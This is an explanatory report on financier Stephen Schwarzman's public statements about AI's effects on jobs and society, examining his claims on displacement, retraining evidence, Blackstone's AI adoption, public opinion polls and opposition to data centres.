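# Stephen Schwarzman on what AI will do to work and society

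## Who is Stephen Schwarzman, and how did he come to speak about AI and jobs?

Stephen Schwarzman is an American financier who co-founded the investment firm Blackstone in 1985 and is still its chairman and chief executive. Since 2018 he has said publicly that artificial intelligence (AI) will put many people out of work and could unsettle society, and also that the United States must not fall behind China in developing it. He has given large sums to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Oxford for work on these problems. Schwarzman (2019) opened a *Washington Post* op-ed by acknowledging that he is not a technologist. He based his argument on his years of judging which companies and industries would grow and which would decline, and wrote that AI was about to change nearly all of them.

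After earning a business degree at Harvard, Schwarzman joined Lehman Brothers, then a leading Wall Street investment bank, in 1972. He became a managing director in 1978 and later chaired the bank's mergers and acquisitions committee, according to *Blackstone mogul warned of ‘urgent need’ for AI preparedness* (Lake, 2026). He and Peter Peterson left to start Blackstone with $400,000. The firm managed about $512 billion in mid-2019, when he gave many of the interviews relevant to this report, and more than $1.3 trillion by early 2026.

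Blackstone began as a small advisory firm whose founders aimed to earn enough from advice to start a private-equity fund. A private-equity firm collects money from pension funds, insurers, governments and rich individuals, adds borrowed money, and buys whole companies. It changes how they are run, sells them after some years, and keeps a fee and a share of the profit. Blackstone moved into hedge funds in 1990, real estate in 1991 and lending in 1998, but it still owns or partly owns hundreds of businesses, called portfolio companies.

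An owner on that scale hears early which managers plan to hire and which hope to do without people. In July 2023 Schwarzman told the heads of the portfolio companies on a video call that working out how to use AI had to be a top priority, according to a February 2024 *Wall Street Journal* profile that Blackstone carries on its website. The firm's data scientists, about 50 by then, could also search LinkedIn for life-science companies that were hiring, since these might soon need to rent laboratories.

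He had also watched one technology empty workplaces. In a 2019 interview with *Fortune*, published in China by 财富中文网 as *38岁创办黑石,今天管理着超过5000亿美元资产*, he recalled that online shopping took about ten years to dismantle the business of shopping centres. Blackstone started buying warehouses in 2011 and became the largest buyer of them in the world. An investor can move into warehouses in a few years, but a shop assistant in a town without one cannot. Schwarzman learns little from owning companies about what happens to such workers once they leave the payroll.

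This report repeatedly uses the terms *exposure*, *displacement* and *retraining*. A job has *exposure* to AI if AI could change its tasks. For example, a receptionist at a dental practice answers the phone, books appointments, sends reminders and calms nervous patients, and a program can now do the first three. The practice may keep her and let her spend the day with patients, which might make the job better, or it may cut her hours. Economists usually report exposure as a share of all jobs, but "40 percent of jobs exposed" is not a forecast of 40 percent unemployment, because people in exposed jobs may keep them. *Displacement* means that she loses the job because the program now does the work, or that the whole occupation disappears for that reason. Schwarzman usually uses the words "dislocated" and "dislocation" for this. *Retraining* means teaching her the skills for a different job,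 such as dental nurse, after she has lost the old one or while it is at risk.

### The bus ride, the question to MIT and the trips to China

Schwarzman traces his interest in AI to 2015, when he sat next to Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, on a bus in Beijing. Both men served on an advisory board at Tsinghua University, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Path to a Better Life* (2019). Schwarzman had given $100 million to Tsinghua for Schwarzman Scholars, a master's programme modelled on the Rhodes scholarships.

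He has told the story of the bus many times, and what Ma says in it varies. In the version in Forbes' *Why Blackstone Cofounder Steve Schwarzman Donated $188 Million To Support The Humanities* (June 2019), traffic holds up the bus for ninety minutes, and Ma calls AI astonishing but warns of "huge unemployment as you replace people with machines". In the *Wall Street Journal* profile five years later, Ma talks about drug development, education and how people in every industry will do their jobs, but not about unemployment. That same week Schwarzman told a conference in Miami that Ma had given him a "road map" to something he had never heard of, as Beltran (2024) reports in *Blackstone CEO Stephen Schwarzman sees peril in “not bright” criminals*. By October 2026 he was describing the bus ride as the origin of Blackstone's investments in AI. He told Bloomberg Television that at the time he had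 no idea what Ma was talking about, according to *黑石CEO揭秘AI投资转折点* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

Only one of these four versions includes the warning about unemployment, and Schwarzman gave that version while announcing a gift for the study of AI ethics. This is no reason to think anyone invented the warning, since the conversation lasted ninety minutes and each journalist picked a few lines from a retelling. But all four versions rely on Schwarzman's memory at least three and a half years after the event, and they are weak evidence that jobs were what struck him in 2015.

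Schwarzman then asked the technology executives he knew what they thought of AI, and they disagreed. In the Miami account, Elon Musk was very cautious, Ginni Rometty, then head of IBM, was very enthusiastic, and Bill Gates was somewhere in the middle. Schwarzman wondered how well-informed people could hold such different views of the same technology, and spent "a bunch of time" learning about it. This fits how he describes his investing in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Stephen Schwarzman*, where he compared it to noticing a piece of white lint on a black dress. He looks for the one fact that does not belong and asks how it got there.

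About a year after the bus ride, Schwarzman met Rafael Reif, then president of MIT, to discuss the scholarship programme, and asked him why AI had not taken off yet. Reif said the theory, which MIT had helped pioneer, was old, but computers were only now becoming powerful enough to put it into practice. He expected the use of AI to accelerate quickly.

Schwarzman found the acceleration already under way in China, where he went often in 2017 and 2018 to raise money for the scholarships. His hosts introduced him to young founders who had grown rich on AI start-ups, and he learned about one company that used AI to evaluate the used cars it sold. The example may have been telling for an investor, because thousands of ordinary businesses pay people to make routine judgements like valuing a second-hand car. But the fear he reported to the *Wall Street Journal* was that the United States was "falling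 behind on the most promising new technology in generations".

Schwarzman worried about China, but not out of hostility. China's sovereign-wealth fund invested in Blackstone's funds and bought shares when the firm went public in 2007, and he says he started the scholarships because he expected American populism to turn against China. He kept talking to Reif through these years, in New York and once at his house in France, which led to his $350 million gift to MIT in October 2018.

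### Two motives, and which he put first

Schwarzman said he raised what he called "the risk element" of AI with Reif and also told him that the United States had invested too little compared with China. He told Forbes he remembered asking how the country could become more competitive.

When Schwarzman discussed his gift to MIT, he emphasized competitiveness. In his statement on the gift, he spoke of harnessing AI responsibly "so that we remain competitive globally". In February 2019 he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he hoped to start an arms race among universities and to shock the federal government into spending more, as the Soviet launch of Sputnik had done in 1957. At the end of that month he appeared on stage with Reif to launch the new college. MIT News' *For founders of new college of computing, the human element is paramount* quotes him as having been interested in "taking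 U.S. competitiveness and really punching it up". He also brought up workers as a matter of ethics, saying it would always be important to think about "the people who get dislocated". In a Yahoo Finance interview around the same time, *Here's why Blackstone’s Schwarzman is making a big bet on artificial intelligence*, he again began with the country's need to compete, complaining that its government had been "a laggard", and then turned to the coming changes in work and health care.

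Four months later, when explaining the Oxford gift, he reversed the order. In Kirka (2019), *US CEO hands Oxford University $189 million for AI studies*, he told the Associated Press that AI could be a great force for good but could also bring high unemployment, and that it "could destabilize society if it happens too fast". He said the gift was meant to protect society. In Fox Business' *Blackstone CEO*, he said that "the dislocation is coming". The change of order may mean very little, since American competitiveness would have been a strange reason to give for funding a building at a British university.

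The statements Schwarzman made when he was not promoting a particular gift are a better guide to his views, and they link AI's effect on the workforce with global competition. In January 2020 he joined the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. His *Pledge letter* (2020) says he funded two large programmes because he had been struck by what AI would mean for "human development, the workforce and global competitiveness". The workforce comes before competitiveness in that list, but the order is weak evidence of his priorities. He said more in the podcast conversation, from about the same time. He began with a "global race" in AI and quantum computing, then said such technologies needed to be controlled before they made the kind of mess that social media had made. His example was a disruption of workforces that could come much faster than the industrial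 revolution did. He called the issue "mega" for both global competition and protecting society.

Schwarzman seems to have made the MIT gift mainly out of concern for competitiveness. The effect on workers seems to have been a real but secondary concern that became his main one for Oxford. He also acted on his concern for competitiveness in Washington, where, according to the *Wall Street Journal* profile, he worked behind the scenes to help pass the Chips and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip-making and authorised more than $80 billion for the National Science Foundation. His private views before October 2018 are harder to know, because the accounts of his early talks with Ma and Reif all date from after the MIT gift.

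### His statements on work and society, 2018 to 2026

His remarks are mostly short, and some are more reliable than others. He signed the op-ed and the pledge letter, so their wording is his. In interviews he speaks loosely, and reporters add words of their own. Di Mento (2026), in *Can a $350 Million Gift Change AI’s Trajectory?*, writes that he was already worried in 2018 about a "potentially disastrous impact" on the American workforce, but that phrase is hers. She quotes him saying something milder, that "we can't just let things happen" with a technology this powerful.

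He is a poor guide to the technology itself. He told the Miami audience that ChatGPT, OpenAI's 2022 chatbot, had arrived with the equivalent of a human IQ of 180 to 200 and that AI would reach 12,000 within three to four years. An IQ score only ranks a person against other people. The average is 100 and a standard deviation is 15 points on most tests, so a score of 12,000 would be almost 800 standard deviations above average, and no test could produce it. His statements are more useful as evidence of what a well-connected owner of companies expects and fears.

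These are among the main ones, in order:

- October 2018, press statement. He explains the MIT gift by the need to harness AI responsibly and stay competitive.
- 23 January 2019, op-ed in the *Washington Post*. This is his fullest written argument, and it includes a passage on truck drivers. On the same day he discussed the possible impact of AI in a five-minute broadcast interview, Fox Business' *Economy's slow a bit, but not a recession* (2019).
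- 28 February 2019, public conversation with Reif at MIT. He speaks of competitiveness and of people who "get dislocated".
- June 2019, press and broadcast interviews about the Oxford gift, with the Associated Press, Forbes and Fox Business. He talks about unemployment, lost tax revenue and the danger to liberal democracies.
- 2019, magazine interview with *Fortune* around the publication of his memoir, *What It Takes*. He says that a huge cut in the workforce brings social unrest in any country.
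- January 2020, Giving Pledge letter.
- May 2020, podcast interview with Lex Fridman, recorded before the pandemic. He gives both motives at length.
- 22 February 2024, conference talk in Miami. Beltran's report has him on criminals, drones and the need for countries to cooperate, with nothing on jobs.
- July 2026, interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy. He looks back on the MIT gift and says the good side of AI will probably exceed what people imagined.
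- October 2026, broadcast interview with Bloomberg Television, mostly about investment. In 金融界's report the fear of job losses comes up as one reason why people oppose data centres, and not as a point that Schwarzman raised.

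## What does he say AI will do to jobs, and what should be done for displaced workers?

Schwarzman expects AI to create many jobs and destroy many others, and he worries most that the losses will come too fast for people to adjust. He has said much less about what should happen to those who lose their jobs.

Workers were part of his case from the start. His October 2018 statement on the MIT gift is mostly about competitiveness, but *MIT Makes Billion-Dollar Bet on Ai and Machine Learning* (insideHPC, 2018) quotes a further sentence in which he asks how technology can benefit everyone, "especially those most vulnerable to the radical changes AI will inevitably bring" to the workforce. He did not say who was most vulnerable.

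In the op-ed three months later, Schwarzman wrote that AI's "detractors" warn of machines rapidly replacing people at many jobs, but he did not say whether he agreed. He cited an article by Thomas Davenport and Vivek Katyal for the view that AI often works best alongside people, for instance when someone has to judge whether online content is inappropriate. He also wanted companies to take the lead on a list of ethical questions, including how to respond to employees' fears about their jobs. He then turned to "workforce disruption" and gave one example, the self-driving vehicle.

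### The 40 percent figure

On the day the op-ed appeared, Schwarzman told Fox Business that AI would "create a lot of new jobs" and also make jobs obsolete. He then said that, according to "some statistics," 40 percent of a workforce "could be affected directly or indirectly" over time. He did not give a source for the figure or a time frame.

This figure measures exposure to AI and is a poor guide to how many jobs will be lost. Earlier in the same interview he said that Blackstone's companies had 600,000 employees. Forty percent of them is 240,000 people. If AI takes over a quarter of each person's tasks and the companies sell as much as before, 180,000 people can do the remaining work, and 60,000 jobs disappear, or 10 percent of the companies' total. If AI also makes their products cheaper and sales rise by a third, the companies need all 240,000 people again. If AI can do the whole of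 each job, all 240,000 jobs could disappear.

The word "indirectly" makes the figure even less precise. It covers both a café that loses customers when the office next door cuts staff because of AI and an electrician who gets more work building a data centre.

### How fast, and how certain

At the MIT launch in February 2019 he asked only for "a focus on the workforce", according to MIT News. His warnings became stronger in June, with the Oxford gift. In the Associated Press interview reported by Kirka, he still spoke only of what AI could do "if it happens too fast". But in a Forbes interview about the same gift he said, "You know this crisis is guaranteed", and added that the important thing was not to let it happen. Those two remarks conflict if taken literally, but he probably meant that the crisis would come unless governments acted first, since he had just complained that most laws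 follow a crisis.

The condition about speed is the most useful part of the warning. If an occupation shrinks over thirty years, employers can mostly stop recruiting and wait for people to retire. If the same decline takes five years, most of those who leave will be in mid-career, with mortgages and the wrong skills for other jobs, and many will be looking for work in the same towns at the same time. On Lex Fridman's podcast, after his comparison with the industrial revolution, Schwarzman asked, "What do we do about that?" He then described the expansion of computer science at MIT.

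### The answer he gave the bankers

In October 2025 Jill Castilla, who runs a community bank in Oklahoma, interviewed Schwarzman at a conference in Washington and asked how he saw labour changing as AI matured. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Community Bank Conference* (2025) has the whole exchange.

He replied that "it's not just labor that's going to be changing" and returned to his claim about a machine IQ of 12,000, which he now put five or six years away instead of three to four. He attributed this forecast to most experts in the field. He said machines would do things humans do now, sometimes more accurately and "way, way faster", with large effects on efficiency and perhaps on government deficits. He expected that in 10 to 15 years, intelligent robots would let rich countries manufacture at about the same cost as anywhere else. He also said AI might double or triple the number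 of new drugs and could give children in poor places first-class teaching tailored to them.

He did not return to the people whose work the machines would do. Even his point about manufacturing was about where goods are made rather than jobs, since a factory that moves back home because of robots may bring few jobs. The rest of the talk covered property, private lending, banking and how to run a firm, and he did not mention unemployment, displaced workers or retraining in any of it.

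One improvised answer to a room of bankers is weak evidence that he had stopped worrying. Still, he had raised the subject himself in 2019 while announcing gifts to universities, and here someone asked him about it directly.

Schwarzman's remarks about hiring in the same talk may matter more. Blackstone surveys its companies on nine concerns, and finding workers had fallen from the biggest about three years earlier to the smallest by October 2025, "because most of them can hire people now". Annual growth in labour costs had slowed from about 5 percent to 3. This is good news for owners, but it means fewer employers are competing to hire people who are looking for work.

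### Three and a half million people in trucking

In the op-ed, Schwarzman predicted that trucking and ride-sharing companies would be among the first to use self-driving vehicles. He asked what would happen to the "drivers, owners and operators", at least 3.5 million of them in trucking alone.

The number is reasonable if it includes everyone who drives a truck for a living. The US Census Bureau also counted more than 3.5 million truck drivers in 2019, but that total includes local drivers who stop every few minutes to carry parcels or drinks to a door. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted just under 2 million drivers of heavy and tractor-trailer trucks in 2018, and many of them worked locally too.

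Software can handle a long motorway more easily than a city street or a loading dock. In *Driverless?* (2018), Steve Viscelli, a sociologist and former long-haul driver, studied what this would mean for jobs. He thought the most likely arrangement was that a person would drive the loaded truck to a depot beside the motorway, the truck would drive itself to a second depot, and another person would take it to the customer. He estimated that this would threaten about 294,000 long-distance jobs, roughly a twelfth of Schwarzman's 3.5 million. He also expected new local driving jobs, possibly more than the industry lost, but with lower pay and less security unless governments intervened.

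That complicates the op-ed's remedy, which is to "develop new opportunities as the demand for drivers declines". In Viscelli's account, new jobs may well appear without anyone developing them. A driver who used to earn a good living driving between Dallas and Atlanta could end up delivering parcels for less, and the employment figures would show no lost jobs.

Self-driving trucks also took longer to arrive than much of the talk in 2019 suggested. Aurora Innovation, an American developer of the trucks, began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, more than six years after the op-ed. By then chatbots were already drafting contracts and writing code. Schwarzman chose the example most people would have chosen in 2019, but it was a poor guide to which kind of work AI would take on first.

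### What he proposes, and whether retraining works

The op-ed's only proposal for displaced workers is the sentence about new opportunities. Schwarzman names no programme, cost or payer. He asks the federal government for "significant increases in funding" to keep the country's technical edge, while on ethics and the workplace he asks it to "step up its coordinating role". He looks mostly to universities to address the ethical questions.

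When he talks about training, he usually means training young people. In the Yahoo Finance interview, *Here's why Blackstone’s Schwarzman is making a big bet on artificial intelligence*, he expects "profound changes in the workforce opportunities" and complains that universities lack the money to train all their students. In an undated interview with the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, he says AI will change the skills Americans need. On the podcast, he was struck that China planned to teach computer science to every schoolchild. He guessed that 5 percent or fewer of American children had any contact with the subject, but admitted he didn't know. Such teaching might help children, but it would not help a driver who loses his job at fifty.

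His most developed idea is to prevent or at least control displacement. He told Forbes that "workforce management issues are going to be determined by what's allowed to happen", and that people who understood what was important about being human would know how to "regulate the introduction of AI". He did not describe a specific rule. A government could tax automation, require long notice of layoffs or license some uses of AI, and the cost would fall on different people in each case.

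The evidence on retraining gives some support to his interest in prevention. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz, Burkander and colleagues, 2017) reports a large randomised trial, funded by the US Department of Labor, of the department's main programmes for low-income adults and displaced workers. The trial randomly gave jobseekers in 28 local areas access to basic help only, basic help and one-to-one help from staff, or both of these and money for training. Help from staff raised earnings, but adding the offer of training money had not raised them further after 30 months. The trial is a fair test of the offer but a weaker test of training itself, because many people without the money found courses elsewhere, and 30 months is a short time to make up for the months spent in a classroom.

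A longer study, Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), has a more encouraging result. It examined Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that offered retraining and extended unemployment benefits to people who had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Some officials approved applications more readily than others, and groups of workers were assigned to officials almost at random, so Hyman could compare similar workers who did and did not get help. In census records on about 300,000 workers, those who got help earned roughly $50,000 more in total over ten years. The yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade, so the programme seems to have sped up people's recovery without permanently raising their pay.

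Fifty thousand dollars is a lot to someone who has lost a factory job. But the programme paid people for a long time while they trained, and officials first had to establish that trade had caused the layoff. It would be harder to establish that AI had caused one. When a company freezes recruitment, reorganises a department and buys a chatbot in the same year, nobody can easily say which of these caused a particular clerk to lose her job.

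### What had happened to jobs by mid-2026

By mid-2026 the evidence did not show the high unemployment that Schwarzman had warned of. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts this with the warning of a white-collar bloodbath by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic has a commercial interest in calming fears about AI, but it also has unusually good information on how businesses use its products, and Amodei had been arguing the opposite of what McCrory wrote.

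Three months earlier, Lichtenberg had reported a less reassuring estimate from Goldman Sachs in *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month* (2026). The bank found that Generation Z, the youngest workers, were affected most.

The estimate is compatible with McCrory's finding. At 16,000 a month, AI would remove 192,000 jobs in a year, a little over one in a thousand of the country's roughly 160 million. A loss that size is hard to see in figures for the whole labour market, even if it weighs heavily on people early in their careers.

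Schwarzman's phrase "the people who get dislocated" describes people who had a job and lost it, but AI can also harm young people who can't get one. A graduate who applies for ninety junior posts and gets none has not been laid off, so she would not qualify for help from a scheme like Trade Adjustment Assistance. If employers use AI mainly to avoid hiring beginners, retraining displaced workers will miss many of the people AI harms, and his interest in educating the young looks more relevant than it did in 2019.

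### What Blackstone does

Schwarzman also directly influences jobs through the companies Blackstone controls. He told the bankers that companies that ignore AI will lose to competitors that use it to cut costs, because those competitors can take their customers or spend more on new products. "The ostrich strategy is not successful," he said in the Federal Reserve talk. Blackstone itself was using AI to screen job applicants and to help write the memos it bases investments on.

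The reasoning is sound, but it undermines his 2019 op-ed, in which he wanted companies to take the lead on the ethical questions, including employees' fears for their jobs. If companies that hold back lose business to those that don't, no company can protect its workers for long by going slowly. Only a rule that binds all of them could do that, which is closer to what he told Forbes. He has described the same pressure as an investor. At an AI conference in Shanghai, he said there would be "big winners" and also losers among businesses, according to Yicai Global's *AI Can Rip Hearts Out Once Developed, Blackstone Chairman Says*. Blackstone cannot sell the businesses it owns as quickly as an investor can sell shares.

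Blackstone has organised itself around adopting AI. In *Vision, Ambition, and Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Rodney Zemmel, who leads the team that works with the firm's portfolio companies, described a two-day meeting of more than 200 of their chief executives. A main theme of the meeting was turning AI into measurable results. Blackstone has also founded a consultancy, Ode, with Anthropic, the private-equity firm Hellman & Friedman and other investors. According to 金融界, Ode does most of the work of spreading AI through Blackstone's companies.

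Zemmel described the approach in Blackstone's *AI at Scale* (2026), a joint interview with John Stecher, the firm's chief technology officer. His team concentrates on six areas, including software engineering, customer experience, content creation and "corporate automation using agents", or programs that carry out a task from start to finish. He complained of pilot projects that "never show up in EBITDA", a standard measure of operating profit. A company can raise EBITDA by selling more with the same staff or by selling the same amount with fewer, and the measure does not distinguish between the two. Zemmel said he wanted AI to do routine work "so people can focus on what they do best", but he gave no figures for jobs added or cut at the firm's 270 or so companies.

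Asked about jobs, he said "historically technology has created more jobs than it's destroyed". Blackstone supports this with a review of research from the Oxford Martin School, dated April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. The history is real and is a good reason to doubt forecasts of permanent mass unemployment. But it concerns totals over long periods, and Schwarzman's fear in 2019 was about speed. New jobs that appear in another city ten years later are little use to someone who has just lost one. Stecher was more guarded than his colleague, expecting "real disruption" and saying the long-term effect on jobs "remains to be seen". A disclaimer on the interview says these are the speakers' personal views.

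Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, is more specific. In May 2026 he predicted "a huge boom in blue collar employment, certainly over the next 5 years", as investors pay for data centres and other infrastructure. His example, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Blackstone Sees AI Heralding ‘Huge Boom’ in Blue Collar Jobs* (2026), was QTS, a data-centre operator that Blackstone backs. He expected QTS to have 40,000 people on its building sites by the end of the year, up from 10,000 a year earlier. Fore (2026), in *Blackstone COO Jon Gray predicts ‘huge boom’ in blue-collar jobs*, presents this as a surge of opportunity in the skilled trades just as AI threatens office work.

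Thirty thousand extra jobs in a year is a lot for one company, and QTS's many competitors are also building. Those jobs would offset about two months of the losses Goldman Sachs estimated, though construction jobs at a site end when the building is finished. The new jobs also require different training. An electrician's apprenticeship in the United States usually takes four or five years, so an office clerk who started one in 2026 would qualify at about the time Gray's forecast ends.

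## Why might the public turn against AI, and what does he mean by sharing its gains?

Construction work is one way for the money in AI to reach people who own no part of it. Schwarzman has said that all Americans should be able to share in AI and that it needs the public's confidence, but he has not said how the sharing would work. His ideas on wages, schools and taxes come from separate conversations about inequality, in which AI hardly came up. He does not seem to have used the word "backlash" about AI. Any theory of an AI backlash attributed to him has to combine remarks he made to different people for different purposes.

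### From lost jobs to an unstable society

Schwarzman told the Associated Press in June 2019 that AI "could destabilize society" but did not explain how. The remark could mean riots, or an election won by a party that wants to ban the technology. In Kirka's report, he compared AI with the internet, whose inventors, he said, thought it was fun and interesting but gave too little thought to cyberbullying, fake news and the effect of both on democracy. He also thought governments were unprepared for AI.

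Five months earlier, Schwarzman wrote in the *Washington Post* that anyone who wants AI to reach its potential must develop it in a way that "increases the public's confidence that AI benefits society". This is presumably because people who distrust a technology will refuse it or vote to restrict it. He ended the article by hoping that AI would be "a net positive for people and workers".

A net positive can still leave many people worse off. Suppose AI makes nine people $2,000 a year richer and costs a tenth person $15,000. The group is $3,000 better off overall, but the tenth person has good reason to vote against AI. Schwarzman set a stricter standard in his undated interview with the Business Roundtable, saying that AI should "benefit everyone in society" and that all Americans should be able to "share in AI's development". The last phrase may refer more to taking part than to money, since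 he had just called for a national effort by government, business and research universities.

He came closest to a theory of backlash when he talked about China. In February 2019 he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had expected Americans to "run out of targets for their frustrations" and to turn on China next, because of its relative economic success. It happened sooner than he expected. The article is not about AI, and the word "backlash" is the reporter's, but his reasoning applies easily to AI. In his account, frustrated people pick a target that is visibly doing well, whether or not it caused their trouble. By 2026 AI companies and their investors fitted that description, though he did not draw that conclusion himself.

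His remedy for hostility to China was a scholarship programme whose graduates would explain the country to outsiders. That might reduce hostility based on misunderstanding, but it would do less to win over people who understand the situation and think they are losing money because of it.

### What there is to share

In April 2019 Schwarzman told CNBC that "half of our society is severely disadvantaged" and that the country needed a "Marshall Plan for the middle class", a reference to the American programme that helped rebuild Europe after 1945. Issues & Insights (2019), an opinion site that thought the plan clueless, lists three parts: a higher minimum wage, no taxes for teachers and more federal job training. Quartz's *Blackstone CEO Stephen Schwarzman says teachers shouldn't pay tax* gives nearly the same list, but puts the technical training in schools, where it would not help a displaced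 worker of fifty as federal job training could.

Later that year, while promoting his memoir at the New York Public Library, he said "we can't have a cohesive society" if 40 percent of people cannot cover a $400 emergency with money on hand. He took the figure from a Federal Reserve study, according to BloombergQuint's *Schwarzman Muses on Bernie Sanders And Shares Concerns*. The 40 percent includes people who would borrow the money or put it on a credit card, and in the Fed's survey for 2018 only about 12 percent said they could not pay at all. Still, this is his plainest statement that hardship threatens social order. He made it when American unemployment was below 4 percent, so he evidently thought society was fragile before AI had much effect on jobs.

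A higher minimum wage would help people who keep their jobs. The federal minimum was $7.25 an hour, or about $15,000 for a full-time year. Suppose an ordering kiosk costs a restaurant $20,000 a year and can replace one cashier. The cashier is cheaper at $7.25 an hour, but at $15 she costs about $31,000 a year, which gives the owner a reason to buy the kiosk. Many employers would keep her anyway because a kiosk can't clean tables, but a policy meant to protect workers from automation would also encourage some employers to automate.

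In Fox Business' *Eliminate teacher taxes?* he says that making teaching "the only tax-exempt occupation" would immediately raise teachers' incomes, and he made the case again at a Bloomberg forum in November 2020. He hoped the money would attract better teachers. Quartz gives average pay of $58,780 for about 4.2 million teachers. A single teacher on that pay, with no children and the standard deduction, owed roughly $6,100 in federal income tax for 2019, about a tenth of her salary. Exempting all teachers would cost around $25 billion a year, which other taxpayers would have to cover. The exemption would help people whose jobs may well survive AI, and people in more exposed jobs would benefit only through any improvement in their children's schooling.

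Cheaper or better goods are another way to share AI's gains. The new drugs and first-class teaching Schwarzman described to the bankers in 2025 could reach people who own nothing, but a clerk who has lost her salary would still need income to pay the rent.

Ownership would give people a share of the profits. Some workers already have a share through pension funds that invest with Blackstone, and a profile of Schwarzman that accompanies the Fox Business transcript mentions the firm's efforts to open workplace retirement accounts to funds like its own. Blackstone would earn fees on that money. People who can't come up with $400 are the least likely to have such an account.

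Schwarzman also told the Chronicle that he would take care of his family and that the rest of his fortune would "ultimately be given away". By June 2026 he was planning an AI-focused foundation that would rank among the ten largest, according to *Stephen Schwarzman's grandfather inspired the Blackstone billionaire's philanthropy* (Lake, 2026). A foundation that size could do a lot of good, but he would decide who benefits, and displaced workers would have no claim on it.

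### The 70 percent tax

In January 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a newly elected Democratic congresswoman, suggested taxing income above $10 million a year at 70 percent. Schwarzman said at Davos that he was "wildly enthusiastic" about the idea. Salon's *Billionaires at Davos fear Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's proposal to tax the super-rich* (2019) explains that he was being sarcastic.

He gave his reasons on Fox Business that week, saying that high enough tax rates discourage entrepreneurs from coming to the country and that socialism "for the most part just simply hasn't worked". He set aside the interviewer's argument that such a tax would dry up philanthropy.

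The point about socialism is weak. The top American income tax rate was at least 70 percent from 1936 to 1980, and the country was not socialist, although deductions meant that few people paid close to that rate. The point about entrepreneurs is more serious, because immigrants start many American technology companies and can choose where to start them. But a founder's wealth comes mostly from the rising value of her shares. The United States taxes such gains at a much lower rate than high salaries, and only when she sells. It taxes much of private-equity managers' share of profits on similar terms. A 70 percent rate on ordinary income could therefore miss most of the gains from AI, and his objection to that rate doesn't address how he would tax those gains.

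About a minute later in the same interview, he said that AI could affect 40 percent of a workforce. Neither he nor the interviewer connected the two subjects. If AI moves income from wages to profits, a government that relies heavily on taxing wages will collect less just as more people need help. He did not say who would pay for the job training and the teachers' exemption.

### How the public felt by 2026

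The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Seventy-one percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, while 5 percent expected more.

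Most of the rise in public concern about AI came within a year of ChatGPT's release. In yearly figures from Pew Research Center (2026), the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, to 52 percent the following summer. It has hardly moved since, given a margin of error of 1.8 points, but age groups have shifted in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026.

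This supports Schwarzman's view that public confidence would be a problem. But he expected rapid job losses to unsettle people, whereas most Americans came to expect the losses before economists could find many of them in the national figures. Most of the young adults who distrust AI also use chatbots, so worry does not amount to revolt.

Opposition to data centres has gone further. QTS, Blackstone's data-centre company, wanted to build on part of a 2,000-acre site beside a Civil War battlefield in Prince William County, Virginia. The project, Digital Gateway, would have had more than 22 million square feet of data centres. The county board narrowly approved it in December 2023 after a 27-hour public hearing. A homeowners' association and a battlefield charity sued, and a judge voided the approval because the county had not given proper notice of the vote. The Next Web's *Blackstone's QTS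 terminates its Digital Gateway data centre project in Virginia* (2026) reports that QTS gave up its last appeal in July 2026, and that opponents blocked or delayed about 75 American projects in the first three months of that year.

QTS had offered the county a share of the gains. *Blackstone's QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia* (Bafna, 2026) reports that the company expected the project to bring thousands of long-term jobs and substantial tax revenue every year. Opponents kept fighting it. The case was decided on a faulty notice, so it can't show what most residents wanted, but it does suggest that jobs and tax revenue won't always win consent. People near such sites mostly object to noise, land use and the demand for water and electricity. 金融界 also cites fears of job losses and of AI getting out of control.

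In April 2024 Schwarzman warned that the AI boom threatened to overload power grids, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blackstone CEO Warns AI Boom Threatens World's Electricity Grids* (2024). Three months later he told investors that growth in data centres and their need for power would bring "unprecedented investment opportunities", according to DatacenterDynamics' *Blackstone has $70bn in prospective data center pipeline*.

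New York has since halted permits for large new data centres for a year, and the governor of Texas has paused two projects to review their use of water and energy. Jon Gray mentioned both in an interview covered by The Brussels Times in *AI investments are anything but a bubble, says Blackstone boss* (2026), and argued that such limits keep the supply of computing power short of demand. A shortage makes finished data centres more valuable, so Blackstone can lose a project to local opposition and still gain on those it already owns.

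Workers' share of income has fallen too, though over a much longer period. Around 1970, employees' pay and benefits were in the high 50s as a percentage of gross domestic income, which is everything the country earns from production. That percentage had fallen to the low 50s before ChatGPT existed.

The decline began too long ago for AI to have caused it. Workers' share of income can also fall while their pay rises, if other income rises faster. Gross domestic income includes an allowance for equipment wearing out, so a boom in chips that last only a few years pushes the workers' share down without making any owner richer. But if Schwarzman was right about how Americans choose their targets, the cause of the decline may not matter much politically.

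### The owner's reply

Schwarzman is among the people who stand to gain most from AI, so a worker who hears him call for shared benefits could fairly ask what he proposes to share. Blackstone manages about $200 billion of data centres, up from $55 billion in mid-2024, and owns a stake in OpenAI. It also finances chips and invests in power plants and cooling equipment. Gray says in Bloomberg Law's *Blackstone's Gray Cites AI Build-Out as Top Driver for Firm* (2026) that eight of the firm's ten best-performing investments in the first quarter of 2026 were in or around data centres, natural gas and battery storage.

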